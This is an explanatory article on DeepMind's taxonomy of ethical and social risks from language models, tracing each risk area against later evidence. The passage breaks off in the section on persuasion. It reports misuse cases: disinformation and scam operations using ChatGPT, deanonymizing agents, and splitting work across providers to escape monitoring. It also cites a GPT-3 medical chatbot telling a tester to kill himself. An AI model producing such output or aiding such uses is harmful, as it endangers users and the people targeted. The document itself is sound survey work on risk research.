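# Weidinger et al.'s taxonomy of ethical and social risks from language models

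## What is the taxonomy, and how was it made?

The taxonomy of ethical and social risks from language models sorts 21 ways these systems can harm people or societies into six areas. It comes from DeepMind, the London artificial intelligence company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Laura Weidinger, a researcher there, published it twice with the same 22 co-authors. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) sets it out in more than sixty pages. *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022) revises it and shortens it to sixteen pages for FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. The taxonomy includes both well-documented harms and anticipated ones that nobody had yet seen a language model cause.

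A language model is a system that assigns probabilities to sequences of words. The models at issue here work through a text in order, so that the probability of a sequence *w* of *T* words (or pieces of words) is the product of the probability of each one given those before it:

p(w) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(w_T | w₁, …, w_{T−1})

Developers train a language model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how probable it considers each possible next word, so that it assigns high probability to the text in its training collection. To generate text, a program draws one word after another according to these probabilities. Laboratories were scaling models up in 2020 and 2021 because larger models performed better. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) recounts the earlier finding that prediction error falls with the number of parameters along a power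 law. GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2020, could attempt many tasks after a few examples in its prompt.

### Origins

Work on the taxonomy began in autumn 2020 and ended in summer 2021. During that period DeepMind was also building Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters that dates from December 2020. The company published papers on the taxonomy and Gopher on 8 December 2021, along with a third on Retro, a design that looks up passages in a text database and so needs far fewer parameters for similar performance.

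Eleven of the taxonomy's 23 authors also co-wrote the Gopher paper, which was released on the same day. In that paper, Rae and colleagues measured toxicity and bias in Gopher, but they referred readers to the taxonomy for a fuller account of the risks, including personal information in the training data and malicious use. They limited access to Gopher to DeepMind's own researchers and advised against putting it into products without further safety and fairness work.

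When DeepMind released the taxonomy, some linguists and AI researchers had already called on technology companies to stop building very large language models. *DeepMind debuts massive language A.I. that approaches human-level reading comprehension* (Kahn, 2021), a report for *Fortune*, described the taxonomy as DeepMind's attempt to inoculate itself against that criticism. Iason Gabriel, one of the taxonomy's authors, told Kahn that language model research could bring a range of benefits if done responsibly.

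The taxonomy drew a good deal on earlier criticism of language models. The main earlier work was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, which appeared in March 2021, while the DeepMind group was still at work. Language models had grown from 340 million parameters in BERT in 2019 to 1.57 trillion in Google's Switch-C two years later, and Bender and colleagues asked how big is too big. They put environmental impact and financial cost first, then discussed training data that overrepresent dominant viewpoints and datasets too large for anyone to document. They also warned that people tend to read meaning into synthetic text that has none. Among other things, they recommended research directions other than building ever larger models.

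The other large predecessor, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, came from Stanford in August 2021. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) surveyed the promise and dangers of "foundation models", their name for large models that developers adapt to many different tasks. They also covered vision and robotics, and uses in law, healthcare and education. They warned that when many products are built on the same model, they all inherit its defects.

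Most of the individual risks in the taxonomy were not new, as Weidinger and colleagues acknowledged. They set out to organise the whole field, and wrote in the conference version that no comprehensive taxonomy of these risks yet existed to guide the evaluation of models. They also argued, as Rae, Irving and Weidinger (2021) did again in the company's announcement, *Language modelling at scale*, that the risks should be considered together because work on one in isolation can make another worse. For instance, methods for reducing toxic output had turned out to bias models against marginalised groups.

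### Aims and method

The stated aims of the 2021 report are to help organisations that work on language models make responsible decisions, to contribute to public discussion of the risks, and to guide research groups in reducing them. Weidinger et al. addressed developers in particular because few people outside a handful of laboratories had access to the underlying models, and because research often turned into products quickly. They added a reader's guide for the wider public, with one-minute and ten-minute routes through the report.

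These aims draw on "responsible innovation", the idea from the study of technology policy that innovators should anticipate a technology's effects while still developing it, involve people with different perspectives, and act on what they learn.

Only the 2022 paper properly describes the method. Weidinger and colleagues began with horizon-scanning workshops, which are structured attempts to spot problems early, and with discussions among DeepMind researchers from several disciplines. They used these sessions to collect risks that had already surfaced in work with language models and to think of ones that had not. They then reviewed the literature to deepen the analysis and catch gaps. The review covered gender studies, philosophy, political science, technical research on safety and benchmarks, policy papers, civil society reports and news articles. Finally, they grouped the risks by common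 themes.

The workshops drew on DeepMind staff. In both versions, the authors wrote that the taxonomy would need further expertise and perspectives. In the 2021 version, they said they hoped to work later with external partners and affected communities, among others.

### The six areas

The table gives the areas as they stood in the 2021 report, with the mechanism the authors assigned to each. They labelled the risks in italics "anticipated" and all the others "observed".

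| Risk area | Mechanism | Number | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Discrimination, Exclusion and Toxicity | The model mirrors natural speech accurately, with the unjust, toxic and oppressive tendencies of its training data | 4 | Social stereotypes and unfair discrimination; exclusionary norms; toxic language; lower performance for some languages and social groups |
| II. Information Hazards | The model puts out private or safety-critical information that its training data contain or imply | 3 | Leaks of private information; *correct inference of private information*; *leaks or correct inference of other sensitive information* |
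| III. Misinformation Harms | The model gives high probability to false, misleading, nonsensical or poor-quality information | 3 | False or misleading information; material harm from it, as in medicine or law; users led into unethical or illegal acts |
| IV. Malicious Uses | People use the model to cause harm on purpose | 4 | *Cheaper and more effective disinformation*; *fraud, scams and targeted manipulation*; *code for cyber attacks or weapons*; *illegitimate surveillance and censorship* |
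| V. Human-Computer Interaction Harms | Applications such as conversational agents engage the user directly in conversation | 3 | *Overreliance or unsafe use through anthropomorphism*; *exploitation of users' trust*; harmful stereotypes through an implied gender or ethnicity |
| VI. Automation, Access, and Environmental Harms | Widely used applications built on the models benefit some groups more than others | 4 | Environmental harm from operating the models; *greater inequality and worse jobs*; *damage to creative economies*; unequal access to the benefits |

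A few of these terms have a narrower sense than in everyday speech. "Information hazard" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a risk of harm from spreading *true* information. Misinformation is false information spread without intent to mislead, while disinformation is false information created to mislead. A conversational agent is a system that uses a language model to talk with its user. Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, like empathy or a stable identity, to that system.

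The taxonomy groups harms by how they arise, so similar harms can appear in more than one area. A false news story belongs to area III if the model got its facts wrong and to area IV if a propagandist asked for it. Privacy comes up in area II, where the model reveals something about a person, and in area V, where the person confides in the model. Area I covers stereotypes that a model picks up from its training data, while area V covers those that a company builds into a product, for instance by giving an assistant a woman's name. The taxonomy separates these harms because the cause of a harm can suggest its remedy. Weidinger and colleagues called the cause only a partial guide, because a later measure, in the product or in public policy, is sometimes easier to carry out than one at the source.

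In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues classed eleven risks as observed and ten as anticipated. An observed risk was a well-documented problem that needed mitigation and tests of what is acceptable. An anticipated risk needed more work to establish how likely the harm was and in what circumstances it would matter. The 2022 definitions are tighter. A risk counts as observed only if there is evidence of it in language models themselves, and as anticipated if it has not yet appeared in them but is likely enough to deserve attention. Weidinger and colleagues expected anticipated risks to become observed ones over time.

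In practice, the distinction between observed and anticipated risks was less strict than the definitions suggest. Both versions of the taxonomy class stereotypes from gendered assistants as an observed risk, although the evidence came largely from voice assistants and other virtual characters. Weidinger et al. noted in 2021 that most dialogue tools at the time did not run on language models.

### The 2022 revision

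For the conference paper the authors kept the six areas and renamed two. Area I became "Discrimination, Hate speech and Exclusion", and area VI became "Environmental and Socioeconomic harms". They also redrew some of the individual risks:

- Under information hazards, the separate entry for sensitive information such as military or business secrets disappeared. One risk now covers leaks of sensitive information of any kind, and another covers correct inferences.
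- Under misinformation, the risk of leading users into unethical or illegal acts became part of the risk of material harm.
- Under human-computer interaction, the 2021 report had treated manipulation and the extraction of private information together, as two ways of exploiting a user's trust. In 2022 each has its own heading.

Two mergers and one division should leave twenty risks, and the headings do list twenty, in groups of four, two, two, four, four and four. Ten are observed and ten anticipated. The abstract and introduction still give the number as twenty-one, perhaps carried over from the year before.

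Two risks changed labels between the two versions. Disinformation moved from anticipated to observed, although much of the evidence was the same. For example, both versions cite a college student who used GPT-3 to write convincing fake news in 2020. The new label therefore reflects, at least in part, a different judgement of known cases. Unequal access to the benefits of language models moved from observed to anticipated, but the paper's summary table still lists unequally distributed benefit among the risks for which evidence exists.

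The presentation changed more than the classification. In the 2021 report, the discussion of nearly every risk outside area VI opens with a short and almost always invented exchange between a user and a model. In the example for false information, a user asks how traffic rules differ between Britain and India, and the model wrongly answers that the British drive on the right. The authors left such exchanges out of area VI because a question and answer can't show environmental and economic effects.

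The 2022 conference paper includes none of the dialogues. For each observed risk, it has one passage on evidence and another on mitigation. The evidence includes stereotyped associations between occupations and gender found in Gopher. Anticipated risks get a shorter treatment in their own subsections. In the 2021 version, most of the advice on mitigation was instead in a separate discussion at the end, organised by where a risk originates, such as the choice of training data, the computation required or the user's intentions.

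### What the authors left out

Both versions cover the risks of *operating* language models. They exclude harms from earlier stages, such as the working conditions of data labelers, hardware supply chains and the environmental impact of training. Weidinger et al. refer readers to existing studies of these harms. They also exclude risks that depend on a specific application, such as a psychotherapy chatbot (the 2022 version's example), because their subject is the underlying model. The one exception is general conversational agents, which area V covers.

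The taxonomy also excludes systems that combine language with images or robotics. Weidinger et al. thought that several of their points would apply to such systems, but that the systems needed their own risk assessments.

The taxonomy also leaves out the benefits of language models. Weidinger and colleagues wrote that they saw tremendous potential in the technology, and that a full ethical evaluation would have to weigh benefits against risks. That would take a separate analysis of the proposed uses, but their aim was to organize the risks.

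Finally, Weidinger et al. excluded risks that depended on capabilities they expected to be several years away, which they described as several step changes beyond the best systems of the time. They also excluded those that depend on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and pointed to the literature on AI safety and existential risk, including Bostrom's 2014 book on the subject. They called the 2021 report "a snapshot in time" and thought it likely that they had missed risks that would become visible only later.

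## How can a model cause harm by what it says?

The first three areas of the taxonomy deal with the text that a model produces, and most of their risks go back to how models learn. Training makes the following average, the "loss", as small as possible. Here x is a passage drawn at random from the source of the training text, and p̂(x) is the probability that the model gives it:

L(p̂) = E[−log p̂(x)]

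A language model's training loss is lowest when its probabilities match how often each passage occurs in the training data. A model with nearly the lowest possible loss would produce insults, home addresses and factual errors about as often as they appear in that data. As Weidinger and colleagues pointed out in 2021, a model that does well on its training objective can therefore still do badly by social standards.

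### Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity

The harm in area I can be allocational, when a system distributes resources or opportunities unfairly, or representational, when the language itself stereotypes, misrepresents or demeans a group. To illustrate allocational harm, Weidinger and colleagues cited an Amazon hiring tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Engineers corrected for such terms, but the tool had learned from a hiring record that favoured men and it continued to favour them, and Amazon dropped the project.

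In a 2021 test by Abid and colleagues, GPT-3 completed analogies by pairing "Muslim" with "terrorist" in 23% of test cases and "Jewish" with "money" in 5%. A reader can see the prejudice in a single answer like these. Other stereotypes show up only when a test looks at many samples, because any one sample might be unremarkable. In stories that GPT-3 generated, for example, female-sounding names came up more often alongside family and appearance, and female characters had less power than male ones.

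An exclusionary norm presents one way of living as the only one, for instance by defining a family as a married man and woman with children. Weidinger and colleagues traced part of this risk to a common way of generating text, which is to always choose the most probable next word. Suppose that 60% of the training text describes families in this way and 40% describes them differently. Drawing words at random in proportion to their probability would roughly preserve that split, but always choosing the most probable word would produce the majority's definition every time.

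Weidinger et al. also worried that models would keep language from changing. A model trained on the text of one period keeps that period's norms, people pick up its phrasing, and their writing then becomes training text for later models. There is now good evidence for the first part of this loop. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, studied more than 880,000 texts from seven datasets. When language models polished or rewrote these texts, they mostly kept the content, but the variance in writing complexity fell by 21–50%, depending on the dataset and model. Rewriting also strengthened patterns associated with dominant characteristics and suppressed others. These results concern style, so they don't show how often current models repeat stereotypes like those in GPT-3.

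Toxic language includes insults, threats, slurs and incitement to violence. Early models could produce it even from innocuous prompts, and developers responded by filtering the training text, the output or both. A typical filter scores each passage for toxicity and removes those above a threshold. It makes mistakes when the same words can be either hostile or harmless. "Queer", for instance, was long a slur, but many LGBT+ people now use it to describe themselves, and a filter that judges only the wording will treat the self-description like the insult. Toxicity detectors also disproportionately misclassify African American English. If developers delete flagged passages from the training text, the model learns less of the language these groups use and handles it worse.

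Models can also perform worse in some languages because they have less training data in them. The large models of 2021 had learned mainly from English or Mandarin Chinese. More than 80 million people speak Javanese, yet Weidinger and colleagues noted that nobody had made a systematic effort to build labelled training data for it. A model may perform worse on the language a group uses, such as a dialect, or on text about the group. For example, it may handle Kurdish history less well than American history. Users can unintentionally hide the problem by switching to whichever language or dialect the system handles best.

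In 2022, Weidinger and colleagues recommended documenting whose language a dataset contains and adding text from underrepresented groups. They also suggested fine-tuning models (training them further on a smaller, chosen dataset) with examples that counteract common stereotypes. They wanted affected groups to take part, because outsiders may not recognise a local stereotype, such as one rooted in caste.

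### Information hazards

A model can violate someone's privacy by leaking information from its training text, or by inferring information about them from patterns in other people's writing. The person affected may not notice a difference, but the two problems have different causes and require different remedies.

A language model can leak personal information because it memorises some of its training text, and larger models memorise more. Carlini and colleagues sampled text from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and estimated in 2021 that at least 0.1% of the samples were copied verbatim from the training data. Only some of the copied passages contained personal details, such as phone numbers and email addresses, but the model produced these without anyone trying to extract them. Weidinger and colleagues also described Lee Luda, a Korean chatbot that disclosed names, addresses and bank account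 numbers from its training data. Its maker, ScatterLab, faced a class-action lawsuit and a fine.

Developers can reduce leaks by removing personal details from the training data, although this is hard to do thoroughly in text collected from across the web. They can also train the model with differential privacy, a mathematical framework that limits how much the model can reveal about any one person in its data. By 2022, researchers had fine-tuned only small models this way, and Weidinger and colleagues considered the method unproven for training from scratch on large web datasets.

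Deleting personal data from the training text and training with differential privacy do little to stop a model from inferring personal details. A model may link a turn of phrase to a city or an age group because thousands of people's posts connect them, and it can then apply that link to a stranger whose data it has never processed. The training text contains none of the stranger's data to delete, and differential privacy is designed to preserve such general patterns. Weidinger and colleagues therefore proposed preventing models from making certain kinds of inference in particular applications.

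The taxonomy classed the inference of private traits as an anticipated risk, but evidence from language models soon followed. For *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) collected 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments and labelled the profiles by hand for eight traits, including age, sex, income and location. They then gave nine models the comments alone. GPT-4 did best, with 85.5% of its first guesses correct overall, including 98% for sex, 86% for location and 63% for income. One illustrative comment complained about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 placed its author in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. The researchers also tested whether the models had memorised the comments and found only a few common URLs and quotations, so the results reflect inference rather than memorisation.

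The 85.5% figure covers only traits about which a human labeller had felt at least "quite certain". Staab and colleagues scored the models on 1,066 such labels, or about two per profile out of a possible eight. GPT-4 therefore came close to human readers where the text held enough clues, at about a hundredth of the cost, but the result does not mean that it could work out 85% of anyone's private traits.

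Models can infer much less about people from sparse text. Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, had models read podcast transcripts and judge whether two speakers shared a sex, accent or age group. On pairs from different episodes, the two strongest models were wrong about sex 38% and 42% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For age, they did little better than chance, but the age labels were unreliable because they came from software that agreed with human listeners only 64% of the time.

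By 2026, models could also search the web, which let them combine inference with looking things up. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent, a model that can carry out a series of steps by itself, named 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. The researchers acknowledged that people who link to their own names are easier to find than most pseudonymous users. False identifications can also do harm if someone acts on them.

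In a December 2026 study by some of the same researchers, *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), agents answered intrusive questions about consenting volunteers using sources that anyone can query online. The agents matched professional investigators at an eighteenth of the cost, which the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 put at about $16 against nearly $300 in *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026). The agents also wrote full dossiers, which 89 volunteers rated 8.2 out of 10 for accuracy on average. In one case, an agent worked out a home address from the family's email domain, which encoded the street and house number. In another, an agent exposed an affair by comparing two relationship timelines.

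Paleka and colleagues argue that the cost of investigating people used to protect most of them, since hardly anyone was worth an investigator's time. If so, a model that can infer personal information cheaply weakens that protection, even when every source is public and the model leaks nothing from its training text.

Defences against inference have developed more slowly. Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments through a commercial anonymiser that deleted place names, ages and other details, and GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time. The model providers' safeguards blocked few requests. Google's models refused most often, at 10.7%. A newer two-part defence for users' text, presented in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026), cut the accuracy of open models on real Reddit posts to below 5%. Only one of its parts works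 with closed models, where the protection is weaker. Research still concentrates on other privacy risks. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on threats beyond memorisation, 5.8% of the published work concerns indirect inference of personal traits.

### Misinformation

Area III starts from the fact that a likely sentence may not be true. A model learns to match text that includes novels, jokes, outdated reports and lies. Removing these would not solve the problem. In an example from Weidinger and colleagues, a model trained on two true sentences, "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat", may then assign a reasonably high probability to "Leila owns a cat".

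A very simple model makes the reason visible. Suppose it predicts each word from the two before it. It has seen "owns a" followed once by "car" and once by "cat", so it gives each a probability of ½. It also starts a sentence with "Leila" or "Max" half the time each. The probability of the new sentence is then

p(Leila owns a cat) = ½ · 1 · 1 · ½ = ¼

"Max owns a car" gets the same probability, so half of what this model generates has no support in its training text, even though that text is accurate. Modern models use far more context and would easily avoid confusing Leila with Max. But they also have to combine familiar patterns in new ways, and the result can be well-formed but false.

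Weidinger and colleagues had two further reasons for expecting errors. Some false sentences look almost exactly like true ones, as with "birds can fly" and "birds cannot fly", and in tests, the earlier models ELMo and BERT did not reliably tell such pairs apart. Other sentences, such as "Obama is president", are true only at certain times, and text often leaves out this kind of context. They argued that the lack of "grounding", a connection between words and the world outside language, might set a theoretical limit on what models can achieve.

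Evidence at the time showed that GPT-3 tended to give common answers instead of correct ones, such as "America" when the answer was a town in Namibia, and that larger models did worse than smaller ones on questions about popular misconceptions. The evidence on material harm included a test of a medical chatbot based on GPT-3. Doctors posing as a patient asked whether they should kill themselves, and the chatbot replied that they should.

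In 2022, Weidinger and colleagues suggested using models that look up passages in a separate body of text or cite their sources, and withholding answers on sensitive subjects. They also listed larger models as a mitigation, because these had on balance become better at factual questions, but thought scale alone would probably not be enough.

#### Scale and grounding

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, supplied a mathematical version of the argument from likelihood to falsehood. A "hallucination" is a plausible falsehood that a model produces. They divided all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assumed that the training text contained no errors at all. They then used the model's probabilities to sort statements, accepting a statement as valid if its probability exceeded 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible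 errors. The test for this sorting draws half its examples from the training distribution and half at random from the errors. Their result is

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv is the share of test examples it misclassifies. The term δ measures miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and the total the training distribution gives them.

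To prove this, suppose the sorting accepts a fraction m of the errors. Each has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates them with a total probability of at least m. Suppose the sorting also rejects valid statements that make up a fraction q of the training distribution. If the model is well calibrated, it gives rejected statements a total probability of about q or more. Valid statements account for at most |V|/|E| of that, and errors make up the rest. Adding the two parts shows that the model generates errors with a probability of at least m + q − |V|/|E| − δ. Since each half of the test counts equally, m + q is twice the sorting error.

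Birthdays are an example. Each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern distinguishes them if the training text never gives the date. The share of facts that appear only once in the text estimates how much remains unseen. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has completed only this first stage of training to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

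This confirms the point of the Leila example and partly supports the doubts about scale. The bound doesn't include the number of parameters, so a larger model is no better on an arbitrary fact that its training text doesn't contain. But better models can avoid other kinds of errors. For example, in ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that the letter D occurs two or three times in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, correctly counted one.

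Nor do the errors have to survive later training. A system could answer from a fixed database and otherwise reply "I don't know", and it would never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues blame the persistence of errors largely on scoring. Of ten prominent benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, so a guess could only help. They propose giving one point for a correct answer, none for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for an error. An answer that has probability c of being right then has an expected score of

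c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if c is greater than t. With t at 0.9, an error costs nine points, and guessing pays only above 90% confidence. Web search, a descendant of the lookup systems that Weidinger and colleagues favoured, reduces errors but does not change this incentive: when a search finds nothing useful, ordinary scoring still rewards a guess.

The theory is less informative about grounding, and it leaves open whether a lack of it imposes a strict limit on models. A model that admits ignorance can avoid falsehoods without any contact with the physical world, which weakens the case for such a limit. But avoiding falsehoods is easier than establishing truths. *Innovation* (2026) explains that the earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, on which this work builds, has no notion of truth beyond membership in the distribution of documents. By that definition, a model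 trained on Wikipedia could repeat all of Wikipedia's mistakes without hallucinating. Kalai and colleagues also set aside cases in which the right answer depends on context outside the conversation, which are the cases Weidinger and colleagues had in mind.

Voting rules are a practical test of such context because they vary by place and change between elections. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR on a test of seven chatbots before the November midterm elections in the US. In October, 14% of their answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in ten for ChatGPT, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in three for Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been off, but the nonprofit behind the test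 said the web version gave comparable results. Chatbots are thus still not dependable on this subject, despite years of larger models and added search. The test does not show whether the errors came from a lack of grounding or from more ordinary causes, such as a failure to look up the current rules.

#### When a more accurate model does more harm

Fewer errors do not necessarily mean less harm. Weidinger and colleagues suggested that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more hazardous than one that is right half the time, because people will come to rely on the better one. They offered no measurements, but the argument is easy to work through. If a model gets a share e of its answers wrong and users leave a share u unchecked, the number of errors that slip through per 100 answers is

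100 · e · u

provided that users check right and wrong answers equally often and catch every error they check. Suppose users leave 90% of the first model's answers unchecked. Its one error per 100 answers then becomes 0.9 errors that slip through. If they leave only 1% of the second model's answers unchecked, its 50 errors shrink to 0.5, and the more accurate model does more damage.

The conclusion depends heavily on the second figure. The poor model makes 50 times as many errors, so the better model does more harm per answer only if users leave its answers unchecked more than 50 times as often. If users left even 10% of the poor model's answers unchecked, they would miss five errors, compared with 0.9 from the better model.

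The argument is stronger when it counts all the questions people ask, because they will consult a reliable model more often and on more serious matters. If they ask the better model ten times as many questions, they miss nine of its errors for every five of the poor model's. This kind of reliance is already common. McQue cites a 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which about half of American adults said they used chatbots, and about 42% of those users said they used them to search for information. That is roughly a fifth of all adults, though the survey figures do not show how many of them check the answers.

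## How can harm come from the way models are used?

Areas IV to VI cover harms that depend on a model's text and also on what people want to do with the model, how they respond to it, and how it affects jobs and resources. In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues classed eight of the eleven risks in these areas as anticipated, so most of their account consists of forecasts that readers can check against later evidence.

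### Malicious uses

#### Disinformation

A propagandist can have a language model write hundreds of texts and then pick the best. In 2022, Weidinger and colleagues thought this might make disinformation cheaper. They also noted that some researchers predicted hiring people to write it would still cost less, and treated the two outcomes as equally possible.

Whether the model saves labour depends largely on how long it takes to select usable drafts. Suppose an editor reads one draft a minute and keeps one in ten. Each usable text then takes ten minutes of paid work, so the model saves labour only if a hired writer would need longer. A better model reduces this time because the editor rejects fewer drafts.

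In October 2026, OpenAI described two influence campaigns that had used ChatGPT, as Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Russian campaign ran a fake research centre in Latin America. It recruited local people, who apparently did not know whom they were working for, and they produced much of the centre's published research themselves. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors and less often to generate fake material. Some of the false claims still spread widely enough to draw official denials.

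The Iranian campaign relied on the model more heavily. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles and pitch them to editors. Nearly 100 articles appeared in about a dozen outlets. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes or replies. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled to write prose that legitimate outlets would accept.

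Weidinger and colleagues were therefore right that propagandists would adopt language models. They thought the biggest danger was arguably false "majority opinions", and cited the automated submissions that overwhelmed a US consultation on net neutrality in 2017. In these campaigns, however, the mass-produced comments achieved little, and OpenAI found that stories placed in established media reached more people than fake accounts did. Propagandists still try to automate their activity on social media. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes accounts that asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms.

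The doubt about hired writers is still unresolved. The Russian operators still used human researchers, but neither news report compares the cost of those researchers with the cost of using a model. OpenAI can also describe only the campaigns it detects, and those may be the clumsier ones.

#### Fraud and targeted manipulation

Weidinger and colleagues describe how language models could save scammers work after the first message. Sending a million scam emails was already cheap in 2021, but in most scams a person took over from the automated message once the victim replied. A model that could keep up the conversation for several rounds would identify the most gullible victims before the scammer spent any time on them. A model fine-tuned on someone's messages could also impersonate that person to relatives or colleagues.

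Criminals now use models in much this way. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that the company banned fraud networks, probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT for scripts, impersonation and conversations with victims. They also used it for translation, which the taxonomy's discussion of fraud does not mention. The report confirms the predicted use but does not show how much more money victims have lost as a result.

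Weidinger and colleagues also worried that a manipulator could train a model on one person's writing, try out messages on it, and send that person the most effective one. The evidence that tailoring makes messages more persuasive is mixed. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study of political persuasion in which personalising the arguments made little difference compared with changing the model's size, training or rhetorical strategy. It also cites a 2024 study in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more influential than generic ones. Neither study tested the full simulation that Weidinger and colleagues imagined.

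#### Malicious code

In 2021, programs written by language models needed much human correction. Weidinger and colleagues expected this to change, and they repeated a warning from the developers of OpenAI's coding model that it could make some kinds of malware cheaper to develop. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025) describes Russian-language groups using AI to try to refine programs that steal passwords or control other people's computers. Most such groups added AI to methods they already used. The prediction was correct, though we can't tell from attempts to improve malware how many attacks succeeded because of a model.

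These cases also show a weakness in the main remedy Weidinger and colleagues proposed for disinformation in 2022, limiting and monitoring access to models. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), an operator may use different models at different stages. Each provider then sees only part of the work, and a request to translate or edit a text may look harmless on its own.

#### Surveillance and censorship

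A text classifier sorts passages into categories, such as hateful and acceptable. Large language models can learn a new category from a few examples, and social networks were already using them to find hate speech. Weidinger and colleagues pointed out that a government could use the same technique to find dissent, a job that had once required millions of human analysts. People who expect surveillance may censor themselves, and censorship could also affect later models, which learn from the text that remains online.

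Charles Rollet (2025) reported evidence of such a system in TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine*. He described a database of 133,000 examples for a language model that flags politically sensitive text, including complaints about rural poverty and corrupt police. The leak did not establish who built the system or how widely it was used, so it confirms the kind of use that Weidinger and colleagues predicted but not its scale. The low-cost investigations by the agents that Paleka and colleagues tested support the prediction that models would make surveillance of individuals cheaper.

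### Human-computer interaction

#### "Mindless" anthropomorphism

People can respond socially to a chatbot even when they know it is a machine. Weidinger and colleagues called this "mindless" anthropomorphism, following a 2012 study by Kim and Sundar in which users found information from a more humanlike chatbot more credible. They worried that a user who notices fluent language might assume the system also has empathy and sound reasoning, and then rely on it for something like psychotherapy. If they were right, telling users that they are talking to a machine would not be enough to prevent the harm.

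Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues tested this in two experiments in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025). In the first, 1,100 people in ten countries talked for about four minutes with a chatbot. They knew it was an AI, and it was instructed not to pretend otherwise. Nearly 68% rated it as somewhat or completely humanlike, and 75% rated it as conscious. The 75% figure suggests more than a mindless reaction, because calling a chatbot conscious expresses a belief about it. Yet when the researchers asked what had made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, while about a third mentioned the flow of the conversation.

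The second experiment tested the later steps of the prediction with 2,400 people in six countries. The researchers varied the chatbot's design and sociability. The most humanlike version had a name, used emojis, varied its response times and showed warmth. Users rated it as more humanlike than the plainest version, but not as more intelligent or competent, and they did not consistently trust it more. Features that increased trust in some countries could reduce it in others. The results therefore support the first part of the prediction well, but whether human likeness leads to misplaced trust depends on the users.

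#### Private information

Weidinger and colleagues wrote that people might confide in a chatbot because it may seem human enough to trust, and also because they may not fear being judged by a machine. They added that a chatbot could steer a conversation towards personal matters, for example by asking how a user is feeling before answering a question about what to cook.

Users interviewed for *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) felt comfortable telling general-purpose chatbots what they would tell a therapist, often without recognising the risks or thinking of hiding their identity. Interviews cannot show whether users were this open because the chatbots seemed human.

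Akbulut and colleagues, including Weidinger and Iason Gabriel, ran a controlled trial to test whether personalisation makes people feel closer to a chatbot. For five days, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot. One version remembered earlier sessions, another had information from a questionnaire, and a third knew nothing about the user. Personalisation changed how people shared information and sought advice, but their sense of closeness depended more on repeated use, so removing a chatbot's memory may not prevent attachment.

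#### Companionship

Weidinger and colleagues foresaw companion chatbots and warned that systems built to hold people's attention might lower their well-being. Experiments so far have had mixed results. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, reports that talking to a companion chatbot temporarily relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger. In another study it covers, daily texting with a randomly assigned person reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot, but the people paired with each other had met briefly beforehand, which may have helped.

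Heavy use looks more worrying. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites a longitudinal experiment in which heavier use of chatbots was associated with more loneliness and emotional dependence, and less contact with other people. Loneliness may also lead people to use chatbots more, so this association doesn't show which causes which. It remains unclear whether chatbots lower well-being, as predicted, and the effect may differ between a short conversation and months of daily use.

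#### Persuasion and manipulation

A conversation partner can influence someone's views by choosing which themes to raise and how to frame them. Weidinger and colleagues expected chatbots to influence users this way, perhaps without the users noticing, and thought human likeness would make it easier. Two large studies from 2026 distinguish open from hidden persuasion.

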